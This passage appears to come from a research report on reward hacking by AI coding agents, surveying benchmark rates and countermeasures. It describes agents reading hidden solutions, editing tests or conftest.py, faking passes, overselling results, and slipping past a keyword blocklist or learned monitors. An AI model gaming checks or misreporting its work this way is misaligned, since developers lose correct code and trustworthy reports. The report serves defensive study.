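These percentages also don't fit directly into the five-obstacle tree. Monitor evasion includes more than test tampering, and the code may be correct even when the agent has evaded a check. Overselling belongs to the extra obstacle in which the developer accepts code without a reported pass. The worked example omitted that obstacle, but a real estimate for a team that relies on its agent's summaries should include it.

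If each session independently had a 1.9% chance of a severe case, a team would have an 85% chance of at least one in 100 sessions. But since one user accounted for so many of the severe cases, many real teams would probably see none and a few would see several.

### Rates when the answer is within reach

Roth and colleagues measured a narrower behaviour under more controlled conditions. They took 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a command-line benchmark, and gave each one a folder containing the reference solution and the tests. A note in the folder explained what the files were for. Software recorded every time the agent accessed these files, so the measurement did not depend on a judge's opinion. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the files under three of the five prompts.

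| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Explicit ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic condition because people rarely know which weakness an agent will find. It roughly halved the rate for four models but did not work for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

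It is debatable whether opening the folder is a hack if the agent wasn't warned against it. In one final report, Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it had read the solution and offered to redo the work without it. But the software recorded only this route, so an agent that obeyed the ban and exploited another weakness would count as honest. The zeros in the last column therefore don't rule out the substitution described above.

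With the general warning in place, agents hacked more on harder tasks, but in half of the runs with a hack, the first access came in the first quarter of the run. So not every hack follows the pattern Anthropic described for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which special-cased tests after repeated failures. An agent may come across an answer while it is still exploring the files.

### Does reasoning training increase the rate?

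Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested whether this training makes models exploit their instructions more often. Two of their eight settings used programming problems with one wrong test. In a third, the agent had to process a set of files, one of which was empty, and could either report the gap or invent an answer. The other five did not involve coding. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

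In each of four pairs of open models, the model given further training had a higher rate of exploitation than the model it was trained from. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170%, where 100% would mean the rate doubled. Averaged over models, the rate rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding ones, to about four times the earlier rate. The smallest rise was in the OLMo pair, whose earlier model had already learned from examples of reasoning.

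The comparison is good evidence that something in the training raises the rate, but it can't isolate the cause. The models might have learned particular exploits that earned rewards, or a style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. Some of the earlier models also struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, so they could not have exploited them.

Letting a finished model reason more had a weaker effect. All six models exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models exploited as much or more with no reasoning, which suggests that exploitation doesn't always result from long deliberation.

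*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a more direct experiment. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks produced reward hacking in all four models tested, whether the prompt described the hacks or the models had learned about them only from documents in earlier training. Prohibitions in the prompt delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks, the result concerns models that already know a weakness exists.

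### Do more capable models cheat more?

Studies disagree on this, and Rogero describes the results as mixed:

| Study | Could an honest agent pass? | What counted as cheating | Cheating by more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | No | Any pass | More, except among Claude models |
| Cursor's audit | Yes | Retrieving a known fix | More, except among GPT models |
| SpecBench | Yes | Gap between visible and held-out tests | Less |

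METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to support the view that capable models cheat more, but *EvilGenie* found that hacking generally fell as models solved more of the problems.

Much of the disagreement disappears if capability has two opposite effects. A more capable model needs to cheat less often, because it can solve more tasks honestly. When it does get stuck, it is better at finding a way to cheat. In simplified form:

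P(hack) = P(stuck) × P(hack | stuck)

Suppose a weak model gets stuck on 60% of ordinary tasks and hacks 10% of those, while a strong model gets stuck on 20% and hacks 30% of those. Both hack 6% of ordinary tasks. On impossible tasks both are always stuck, so the weak model hacks 10% and the strong one 30%. An experimenter could therefore change how the two models rank by changing how hard the tasks are. The formula leaves out agents that hack without being stuck, as many of those in Roth and colleagues' experiment may have done.

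Roth and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that both a model's cheating rate and its rank among other models depend on the benchmark. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two other benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie, with 100 samples each. All four models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and on at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the solution folder most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

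How often these obstacles occur also depends on what the agent can reach. Claude Opus 4.8 Max often copied fixes from the web in Cursor's audit, but Claude Opus 4.8 did almost nothing suspicious in Gui's sealed environment. In one task it searched the installed packages, which was a reasonable way to repair a build problem. Gui concludes that recent Claude models have overcome the earlier problem, but this seems too strong given Cursor's result. Perhaps the model readily uses the web when it can, but does not hunt for hidden answers without it.

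Training is the remaining difference, and it may explain the exceptions in the table. Two developers can reward very different behaviour while training equally capable models. When a model gets stuck, its training strongly influences whether it does what its capability makes possible.

### From a benchmark rate to a working project

A benchmark can show that an obstacle is possible and measure how often it occurs under stated conditions. To estimate the obstacle's frequency in a real project, a developer also needs to know how often those conditions arise there.

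How often an incorrect test leads to wrong code depends on how common such tests are and how often the agent satisfies them. In the review of SWE-bench Pro described earlier, 2% of the tasks had tests that contradicted the instructions. If an agent satisfies such tests 78% to 100% of the time, they will lead to wrong code in roughly 1.6% to 2% of tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 5.6% of Ghosh's runs with one wrong test, the estimate falls to about 0.1%. Both estimates assume that contradictory tests are as common in the developer's project as in the benchmark and that the agent treats them the same way.

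Benchmarks can also make agents look better than they are. Most give an instruction once, whereas real users often keep asking for a better result. *Chasing the Public Score* examined how agents respond to repeated pressure to raise their score on a file when its correct answers are in their workspace. In a preliminary task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited those answers within 10 rounds. Agents can also look better than they are when they are aware of being tested, as discussed earlier.

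Collections of incidents are useful evidence of what can go wrong and how badly, but we can't estimate probabilities from them without knowing the total number of sessions. *Your AIs don't do what you want, this is really bad* reports more than 3,000 examples of reward hacking in real use, some of which cost thousands of dollars, but not the number of sessions they came from.

A team's own sessions provide the most relevant data. If a team checks 300 comparable sessions and finds no tampering, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, provided that its check would have caught every case. That condition is hard to meet, as METR's detection methods in 2025 produced many false alarms and still missed some hacks. The team also needs a new estimate whenever it changes models. Fable 5.2 cheated much less than Fable 5.1 in peralice's experiment, but the next change of model may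 not bring an improvement.

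## Choosing countermeasures and checking them for new obstacles

Once a team knows roughly how often each obstacle occurs, it can choose countermeasures for the serious ones. Each countermeasure, or resolution, can create new obstacles.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier give an example from the London ambulance service. The dispatching software allocates an ambulance and prints an order at its station, but the crew may send a different ambulance. The designers could prevent this by leaving the incident's location off the printed order and showing it only on a terminal inside the allocated ambulance. But if that terminal breaks down, the crew doesn't know where to go.

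### Nine ways to resolve an obstacle

Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe strategies for eliminating an obstacle, making it rarer, or tolerating it. The examples in the third column are theirs.

| Strategy | Aim | Example | For a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | Eliminate | A meeting scheduler asks people when they are free instead of reading diaries they forget to update | The developer reads the code instead of relying on tests |
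| Agent substitution | Eliminate | A secretary answers for somebody who ignores email | A separate service runs the tests, so the coding agent no longer reports its own result |
| Prevention | Eliminate | Automatic brakes keep a train below the speed limit | Write-protection keeps the agent from editing the tests |
| Weakening an over-ideal goal | Eliminate | An ambulance must arrive unless it breaks down | The code must pass every test that agrees with the specification |
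| Changing the environment | Eliminate | The printed order omits the location | The developer deletes the project history that contains the fix |
| Reduction | Make rarer | Libraries fine people who return books late | Training penalises agents for hacking |
| Restoration | Tolerate | Somebody resends a paper that a reviewer has lost | The harness puts the original tests back and runs them again |
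| Mitigation | Tolerate | Somebody who can't attend a meeting sends apologies | An agent that can't pass a test explains why |
| Doing nothing | Tolerate | The consequences are insignificant | The developer accepts the risk in a script that will run once |

Sending apologies is weak mitigation, because it achieves only a weaker version of the goal. Strong mitigation achieves the higher goal even though the subgoal has failed. In a mine, for example, an alarm can get the miners out when the pumps can't remove the water fast enough. A software team can release new code to a few users first and switch back to the old version if something goes wrong. Most users then still have working software, even though the team accepted wrong code.

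Weakening a goal usually makes other goals more demanding. If the agent only has to pass the tests that agree with the specification, somebody has to decide which tests those are.

When two resolutions cost about the same, van Lamsweerde and Letier prefer the one that deals with more obstacles. This favours checks on the finished code, since a good set of held-out tests can expose wrong code whether the agent special-cased the visible tests, edited them or made a mistake.

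### Read-only tests as a worked case

Suppose a developer worries that the agent will change the test for 9 in the `is_prime` task, and makes the test file read-only. This preventive measure adds the goal "nobody edits the test file during the session". The analyst now negates both that goal and its purpose, which was to have the harness run the supplied tests.

The agent may be able to bypass the protection. An agent with administrator rights can remove it. On many systems, an agent that can write to the folder containing the protected file can rename that file and put another in its place.

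Even if the test file stays intact, the harness may not run it as the developer expects, because the harness loads other files too. pytest, a common harness for Python, automatically loads `conftest.py`, which can change which tests run and how their results appear. A settings file can point the harness to a different folder. Making the test file read-only therefore introduces the assumption that the developer supplied every file the harness loads, apart from the submitted code.

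*The Verification Horizon* reports that a Qwen model tampered with the expected results of tests in 3.7% of attempts at its training tasks and with the evaluation harness in 8.3%. Protecting only the test files would have missed the harness tampering, which was more common. The environment already had some protections, and attempts with either kind of tampering passed less often than average (47% and 41%, against 60%), so much of the tampering probably gained the model nothing.

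Read-only tests also don't prevent special-casing, as ImpossibleBench found, and they stop an honest agent from repairing a wrong test or updating a test when the task is to change what the program does. The developer can let the agent propose such edits and have a person approve them, but that person then has to judge whether each edit is a repair or a hack.

Restoring test files is often better than preventing the agent from editing them. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training agents on several kinds of task, isolates the protected test files and restores them so that an agent's edits to them can't affect the final score. The agent can still edit its own copy. This approach assumes that the list of files to restore covers everything relevant that the harness loads. If `conftest.py` is not on the list, restoring the test files doesn't help.

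### Hardening the environment

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by Kunvar Thaman, provides the best evidence that such changes work. It gives agents multi-step tasks that they can solve honestly, such as cleaning data or searching logs, and records whether they take shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers that the grader used and copied them in two steps. When Thaman hid that file, o3 did the work honestly.

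Thaman compared an ordinary environment with one that had four protections: fewer accessible files, randomised file names or codes, checks that the agent had carried out each step, and a stricter grader outside the agent's reach. Across 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%).

Each protection alone left a rate between 3.8% (the stricter grader) and 5.2% (randomisation). If each had cut the rate by the same proportion in combination as alone, the four together would have left 1.3%; the actual rate was slightly lower. Closing several routes at once leaves an agent fewer to switch to.

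But the benchmark detects exploits with fixed rules, so it could miss new ones. The models also encountered the protections only during the test, so they had no chance to learn the protections' weaknesses. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

### What happened when Qwen blocked one route

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent trained to repair real projects. To keep it from finding the official fixes, the team removed each project's branches and tags, and its links to the online original. Later in training, the agent tried to restore the link, download the project again, or fetch its history with general-purpose download tools.

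Agents need network access to install packages and read documentation, so the team kept it and blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", telling the agent that the action was prohibited. After inspecting runs by hand, the team concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the hacking.

An obstacle analysis of this rule reveals gaps. The rule checks the text of a command, so an agent could put the download in a script and then run the script with a command that contains neither the link nor the word. It could also find the fix on a site the rule doesn't recognise. The rule also blocks an honest agent that tries to download a library from its repository. The inspection's conclusion may well have been correct for the agent at that stage of training, but a later agent could still find one of these gaps.

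Other developers have had similar trouble with partial removals. *AuraForge* (2026), which trains coding agents to write secure code, found that hiding only the changes that contained the answer was not enough, because a feature usually develops over many changes by different people and agents used the ones that remained. Agents also recovered the code from installed copies of the package, including copies in the Python environment that ran the agent itself. *Maco-RL* had to remove installed copies, build files and parallel source folders as well as the history. Cursor's harness, which replaces the whole history and permits only approved sites, is less likely to leave such gaps because it doesn't need a list of everything to remove.

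### A monitor that changes during training

By June 2026, the Qwen Team had concluded in *The Verification Horizon* that hardening the environment was not enough, because agents still actively looked for answers. In the hardened environment, the model retrieved a finished solution in only 4.3% of attempts. But 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall, so training would still reward the behaviour.

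The team added a monitor that checks everything the agent does in an attempt against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix online. Training penalises attempts that match. A reviewing agent periodically inspects recent attempts for new shortcuts and adds any that recur to the list.

The table shows the average results on three benchmarks for a model trained with and without the monitor.

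| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, and the monitor found a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, and the monitor found no shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by about eight points, as expected if the agent had stopped using shortcuts to pass tasks it couldn't solve. But the same monitor was used both to penalise the agent and to measure the result, so an agent that learned a shortcut outside the list would also turn flagged passes into unflagged ones. The regular reviews make this less likely, but they also depend on a model detecting the shortcut.

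In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the agent improves. A good check should be practical to run at scale, reflect what the user wants, and withstand an agent that tries to exploit it, but the team thinks most existing checks manage only two of these. Expert reviewers, for example, understand what the user wants but can't review millions of attempts. An obstacle that the analyst once judged acceptable may therefore become unacceptable with a new model.

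### Giving the agent something else to do

Blocking a route does not help an agent that faces a wrong test and has no approved way to deal with it. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents a tool for reporting the problem. The study ran eight models five times on each of the nine *EvilGenie* problems with faulty tests, under several conditions. Some conditions included the reporting tool, and some included a policy document that defined reward hacking and listed prohibited behaviour. Another had neither, only a short ban in the prompt with the same definition.

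| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 23.6% |
| Short ban in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy document | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and policy document | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never hacked. The other two, both Gemini models, hacked at rates of 24.4% and 17.8%. Of their 19 hacks, 15 were edits to the test files, so restoring the original tests would be a natural complement to the tool and the policy.

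The agents used the tool to report real defects, not simply to avoid work. Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the real defect, and agents solved about the same share of problems with both measures (52.5%) as with neither (50.6%). The reports also gave the developer new information. Agents voiced concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of all runs but mentioned it in the final answer in only 12%, even though they could have reported the problem there without any tool.

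The prompts that introduced the tool also told the agent that reporting is always preferable to gaming the tests, so the tool's apparent effect may come partly from that advice. Gomez chose models that hacked in at least 8% of runs without countermeasures, and every problem had a defect, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary projects.

The study counts every edit to a test file as a hack, even when the submitted solution is correct. In the four conditions other than the short ban, agents edited test files in 95 runs, 70 of which produced a correct solution. For a developer whose goal is correct code, most of those edits were not obstacles, and the countermeasures were somewhat less valuable than the table suggests.

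A reporting tool also relies on new assumptions. The agent has to use it, and with both measures in place the agents did so in only 26% of runs. Somebody has to read the reports and correct the tests, and the reports have to be true. They nearly always were here, but Gomez cites an experiment with several competing agents in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate their rivals.

### What long lists of prohibitions cost

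The policy document in this study forbids seven kinds of behaviour, from changing expected results to making comparisons always succeed. A list like this takes effort to write, and the agent has to read it on every task. It also can't be complete, just as no list of specific obstacles can be. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, one agent ran the scripts in a forbidden folder because the rule only mentioned reading them. A broad prohibition such as "Never change a test" forbids too much, including honest repairs to tests.

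The measured cost is modest. Runs with the policy document alone cost 14% more than runs without countermeasures. But with the reporting tool added, Gomez found no detectable difference, and runs with the short ban cost 16.6% more than runs with both the document and the tool. So the document's length doesn't seem to be the main source of the extra cost. Gomez suggests that a prohibition makes agents deliberate, and that the tool gives them a way to resolve the question. The policy document also worked better than the short ban, even though both contained the same definition, which is some evidence that spelling out the prohibitions is worthwhile.

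The results for individual models are less reassuring. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked in 24% of runs without countermeasures, 31% with the policy and 49% with the short ban. With 45 runs per condition, the smaller increase could easily be due to chance. Still, a team should check that a prohibition works on its own model.

Another instruction can also override a prohibition. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* tested a written set of principles against reward hacking on Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. The principles cut the model's hacking on tasks with contradictory tests from 27% to 2% of runs. Adding a message from the "task owner", which said that passing the tests was the only goal and that the agent should disregard any rule that prevented it, undid most of the improvement. Few users would write such a message, but a company's general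 policy could conflict in a similar way with a user's urgent "just make the tests pass". A short statement of which instruction takes priority may help more than adding prohibitions.

### Changing the agent itself

None of these measures changes what happens inside the model, but the same study also tried methods that do. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared activations from sentences in which the model planned a hack with those from sentences in which it refused, and found a direction in the space of activations that corresponds roughly to hacking. They could then push the activations in the opposite direction during a run. They also tried a gentler method that intervenes only when the activations pass a threshold in the hacking direction.

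The best result came from a steering direction that the researchers trained to make honest statements more likely and hacking statements less likely. With it, the model hacked in none of 60 runs. It also solved 82% of the ordinary versions of the tasks, compared with 75% without steering, though the difference could be chance. The gentler method reduced hacking to 3% or less at several settings, without a significant loss of ability.

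These figures come from only 30 tasks, and steering did not clearly beat the written principles. *Mitigating Reward Hacking* argues that steering should be harder to undo with an instruction, but reports no test of steering against the task owner's message. Steering also needs access to the model's activations, which users of a commercial model over the internet don't have. On a set of non-coding prompts, the strongest steering setting cut reward hacking from 42% to 6% but raised the share of unusable answers from 4% to 11%.

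A more common proposal is to train agents to have no inclination to hack. On this view, specifying the task better leaves that inclination in place. The proposal has considerable merit. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly on examples exploited weaknesses in 0.6% of runs, and the one trained by reinforcement learning without such examples did so in 13.9%. Their training differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but both models got the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the difference. For a developer, choosing a different model may be the easiest countermeasure.

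*SWE-Master* (2026) hints that restrictions during training can have a lasting effect. Its training environment intercepted attempts to look up the official fix and returned a warning. When the researchers later lifted the restriction, the agent's performance fell slightly instead of rising. They think it had never learned to use the lookups well. This lack of skill at cheating is useful but may not last through further training.

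Training still requires the analysis, because it must distinguish good attempts from bad ones. If it uses tests to do this, it depends on the same assumptions about them. Penalising whatever a monitor detects, as the Qwen Team does, is also risky. *Mitigating Reward Hacking* warns against training on the signals of a monitor that reads activations, because capable models can learn to disguise those signals. A monitor that reads commands is harder to deceive in that way, but an agent can still learn which commands the monitor misses.

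Training an agent well also doesn't fix a wrong test. The agent can at best report the problem, and someone must have told it that reporting is acceptable. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks but used them in 1.8% of runs on harder versions. That increase is too small to be significant by itself, but none of the 13 models hacked less on the harder versions. It seems sensible to choose a model that rarely hacks and still protect the tests.

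### Countermeasures for each assumption

The table groups the options by assumption. The last row covers the condition that the developer accepts code only after the harness reports a pass.

| Assumption | Useful countermeasures | Main cost | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful verdict | Change the environment: compare results outside the process that runs the submitted code | Engineering work and slower tests | Deliberately broken code gets a pass |
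| Unchanged tests | Restoration: run the original tests and settings. Prevention: write-protect them | The agent can't repair a wrong test | Code passes in the agent's workspace but fails with the originals |
| Same behaviour | Change the environment: test in a copy of the real setting, with the test files out of the code's reach | Keeping the copy up to date | The same input gives different results in test and in use |
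| Representative tests | Reduction: held-out tests of different kinds. Goal substitution: a person reads the code | Writing the tests, or reading the code | A gap between visible and held-out results |
| Correct tests | Weakening: the specification takes priority. Mitigation: the agent reports conflicts | Somebody has to settle the reports | Several independent solutions fail the same test |
| Answer out of reach | Change the environment: remove old versions and restrict the network | The agent loses honest uses of the web | Scores drop when the restriction begins |
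| Developer waits for a pass | Agent substitution: a separate service runs the tests and sends the result | Small | The agent's summary disagrees with the service's result |

Developers can also look for wrong tests before an agent sees them. *The Verification Horizon* describes an automated judge that explores a project and checks whether its tests match the instruction. When given examples and the official fix, the judge reached 76% precision and 87% recall, which makes it useful for filtering thousands of training tasks but not reliable enough to settle a dispute about a single one. The Qwen Team also found that poor tasks were much more common among those the model never solved. If every attempt at a task fails, the developer should check the tests before concluding that the task is hard.

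### A better request for `is_prime`

The developer originally asked the agent, in effect, to "write `is_prime` and make the five tests pass". The left-hand column below replaces that request, and the agent would receive it as one continuous instruction.

| Instruction | Obstacle it answers |
|---|---|
| Write a function `is_prime(n)` in `prime.py` that returns true if the whole number n is prime and false otherwise. Numbers below 2 are not prime. | The agent pursues a pass instead of correct code, and the tests leave out 0 and 1 |
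| The five tests are only examples. I will also check other numbers. | The function recognises only the tested numbers |
| If a test contradicts this description, follow the description, leave the test failing and report it in `notes.md`. | A test is wrong, and the agent fits the code to it |
| Do not change the tests or the files that run them. | The agent changes a test or interferes with the harness |
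| The result must depend only on n. | The function reads the test file, or counts how often the harness has called it |
| If you cannot finish, submit what you have and say what is missing. That is an acceptable result. | The agent fakes a pass, or claims one in its summary, because it sees no other way to finish |

An evaluator would add "write the function yourself, without looking for a finished one", but a developer doesn't need this clause and would be worse off with it.

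The instruction enforces nothing, so the environment has to back it up:

| Arrangement | Obstacle it answers |
|---|---|
| Before the session, the developer checks the five expected results against a published list of primes | The developer believes that 9 is prime |
| A separate service copies only `prime.py` into a clean environment with the original tests and settings | The agent has changed a test, a settings file or `conftest.py` |
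| The function runs in its own process and must answer each number with the plain text "true" or "false". The service compares the answers outside that process and counts a missing answer as a failure | The code ends the program early, or returns an object that equals everything |
| The clean environment matches the one in use, and the function's process can't read the tests | The function looks up the expected answers |
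| The service checks every number from 0 to 10,000 against a slow, simple program, and then 100 random numbers between 10,001 and one million, which it picks after the agent submits | The function is wrong on numbers that the five tests leave out |
| The service sends its result directly to the developer | The agent says that the tests passed when they did not |

For an evaluator, the service would also block the network and remove any installed package that can recognise primes.

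These arrangements catch all five faulty versions of `is_prime` from earlier. The function that returns true only for 2, 3 and 7, for example, fails on 5. But the new design has its own obstacles. An agent that guessed the range could store the 1,229 primes up to 10,000 and return false for everything larger. About 8% of the numbers between 10,000 and one million are prime, so the chance that 100 random ones include no primes, and so fail to catch this function, is about one in 3,000.

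The slow program may itself be wrong, particularly if the coding agent wrote it, so the developer should write or at least read it. The instruction leaves out how large n can be and how fast the function must be, so the tests would still be unrepresentative if the developer needs the function for numbers with hundreds of digits. The clause about contradictory tests could give an agent an excuse for leaving a correct test failing, although the service would still report the failure. The agent's notes are useless if nobody reads them.

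The developer could add a countermeasure for each of these obstacles, but would then have to check those countermeasures for new obstacles too. For a function as short as `is_prime`, this soon stops being worth the effort, because the developer can read the code in less time than it takes to set up the clean environment. The full set of countermeasures makes sense for a company that runs thousands of such tasks, or for code too long for anyone to read.

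## Judging which obstacles could have been foreseen

The countermeasures for `is_prime` address failures that coding agents had already produced, and countermeasures are easy to think of after a failure. An evaluator with a new kind of task has to find the obstacles first. A fair test of the method is therefore whether an analyst could have found the documented obstacles before the failures happened, provided that the judge uses only what was known then.

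### A standard that limits hindsight

People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) warns readers about this hindsight bias before telling stories whose endings look obvious in retrospect.

To limit the bias, imagine an analyst at the end of 2024. Anthropic has not yet described special-casing by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR has not yet reported on o3. The analyst can read the task's files, the documentation of the software involved, and anything that researchers have published. Each obstacle gets a grade according to what the analyst would have needed to find it:

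- Grade 1: the obstacle follows from negating a stated assumption.
- Grade 2: finding it also takes a technical fact that somebody had already documented, for example that Python lets programmers redefine equality.
- Grade 3: finding it takes knowledge of how agents behave that nobody had yet.

This grading is new to this report. It measures what somebody could have worked out in advance, so a low grade does not mean that anyone was negligent.

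For grade 1, an obstacle has to be specific enough for a developer to choose a countermeasure. The five assumptions together guarantee correct code, so every failure violates one of them or the rule that the developer waits for a reported pass. If vague obstacles counted, an analyst who wrote "the tests are not representative" could claim to have foreseen a large share of the cases.

The list of assumptions is also suspect because it was written after the cases. An assumption that people thought of only because an agent violated it does not show that the obstacle could have been foreseen. Most of the five appear independently in the testing research described earlier. The exception is the assumption that nobody changes the tests, which needs a precedent from elsewhere.

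The kind of obstacle, the exact method and the frequency are separate things to foresee. For example, o3 returned an object in place of an array, and the object compared as equal to any tensor. The kind of obstacle is that submitted code can influence the comparison. The exact method is overriding PyTorch's equality operator in a particular way, and the frequency is how often o3 does something like this. A developer can often choose a countermeasure knowing only the kind. Comparing plain values in a separate process stops this object and variants that nobody has invented yet. Deciding how much effort to put into the countermeasure requires some idea of the frequency.

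### What program repair had already shown

People were using programs to make tests pass before coding agents existed. GenProg, an automated program repair system that doesn't use a language model, takes a faulty program and a set of tests and makes many altered copies of the program. The more tests a copy passes, the more new copies GenProg makes from it, and it alters those in turn. A 2012 paper reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

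Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems:

| System | Bugs reported as fixed | Of these, bugs for which no patch gave the right outputs even on the test inputs | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 37 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 14 | 2 |
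| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Many patches had passed because some tests checked only that the program exited with code 0, the usual signal for success. These tests were not correct, in the terms used here, because they ignored the program's output and so accepted programs that violated the specification.

Other patches did give the right outputs on the test inputs, but mostly by removing part of the program. Of GenProg's 110 patches of this type, 104 were equivalent to deleting code or inserting a single statement that returned from a function or ended the program early. The tests barely covered the missing features. Some patches removed important checks or introduced security holes. In these cases, the assumption that the tests are representative was false.

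Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, but Kali's patches were correct for only three. If a program that cannot do the job passes the tests, the tests don't measure whether other programs can do it. Anybody could copy this control with little effort.

Qi and colleagues found that, with better tests, GenProg produced no patches for the bugs it had previously patched wrongly. That result probably doesn't carry over to modern agents, because they can often write the correct code. But their more general conclusion still applies, that tests that suit human developers may not suit a system that generates patches automatically. They published this a decade before the cases in METR's report.

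According to Qi and colleagues, 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the programs did. Asking a repair system to reproduce those changes may have been unreasonable, but the tests should still have rejected the wrong patches.

People can also overlook a foreseeable obstacle for a long time. Several publications had discussed these patches before Qi and colleagues checked them, but Qi and colleagues could find none that had systematically analysed whether the patches were correct. One study even asked developers how easy the patches were to maintain.

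### Programs that deleted the answers or played dead

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who use digital evolution, in which programs or simulated creatures compete and the best ones reproduce. The editors chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes show what can happen but not how often.

Three of the anecdotes involve GenProg. In one experiment, the tests for a faulty sorting program checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the expected output, which the researchers kept in text files. One evolved program deleted those files, and the scoring function then gave that program and all the others perfect scores. A third experiment limited the processor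 time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no processor time.

By 2018, there was a published case that broke the assumption that the tests stay unchanged. A program under test had deleted the files containing the expected results, and its test harness had counted the missing files as a success.

The closest precedent for code that behaves differently under test comes from Charles Ofria's work on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. Ofria wanted to eliminate any mutation that made an organism copy itself faster, so the system measured each mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment. Copying speeds in the main population rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying.

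Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

The second round matters for coding agents because matching the test environment to real use, a natural way to protect the same-behaviour assumption, does not help against code that behaves randomly. Such code may pass a test by luck and then give a different answer to the same input in use. A developer would have to run each test many times or monitor the code after release.

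AI safety researchers were also collecting cases. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented small environments for testing reinforcement learning, including one for "reward gaming" and one for an "absent supervisor", which tests whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) started a public list of systems that met their stated objective without doing what the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), written for DeepMind, explained the idea with the example of a student who copies somebody else's homework, much like an agent that looks up the official fix.

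Some warnings before 2025 were specifically about language models or coding benchmarks. In 2024, Denison and colleagues published a study of reward tampering in large language models, and *SWE-Bench+* manually inspected an agent's results on SWE-bench. According to *TestJack*, excluding patches that passed only because of weak tests or leaked solutions cut the agent's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

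Analysts in 2024 lacked evidence about agents that understand the request. METR points out that a lack of understanding could explain the historical examples. An AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for instance, had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to work. GenProg also altered programs blindly. Because a language model can say what a sorting function is for, an analyst could reasonably have expected a model that understood its task to behave better.

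### What the London ambulance analysis can prove

The best-known retrospective test of obstacle analysis concerns the London ambulance service, whose new dispatching software failed twice, in October and November 1992. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry report. They began with the goal that every incident is resolved and refined it until each subgoal belonged to one agent, such as the software, a radio operator or an ambulance crew. They then derived obstacles to these subgoals and compared them with what had happened.

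The derived obstacles covered the various problems in the two failures, along with many others that could have occurred but did not. The published comparison covers the subgoals for mobilising an ambulance and for knowing that it has been mobilised. It has about 35 main entries, of which eight match reported events. For example, crews took a different vehicle from the one the software had allocated, and pressed status buttons in the wrong order or not at all. The list also includes an unreadable printed order, which nobody reported.

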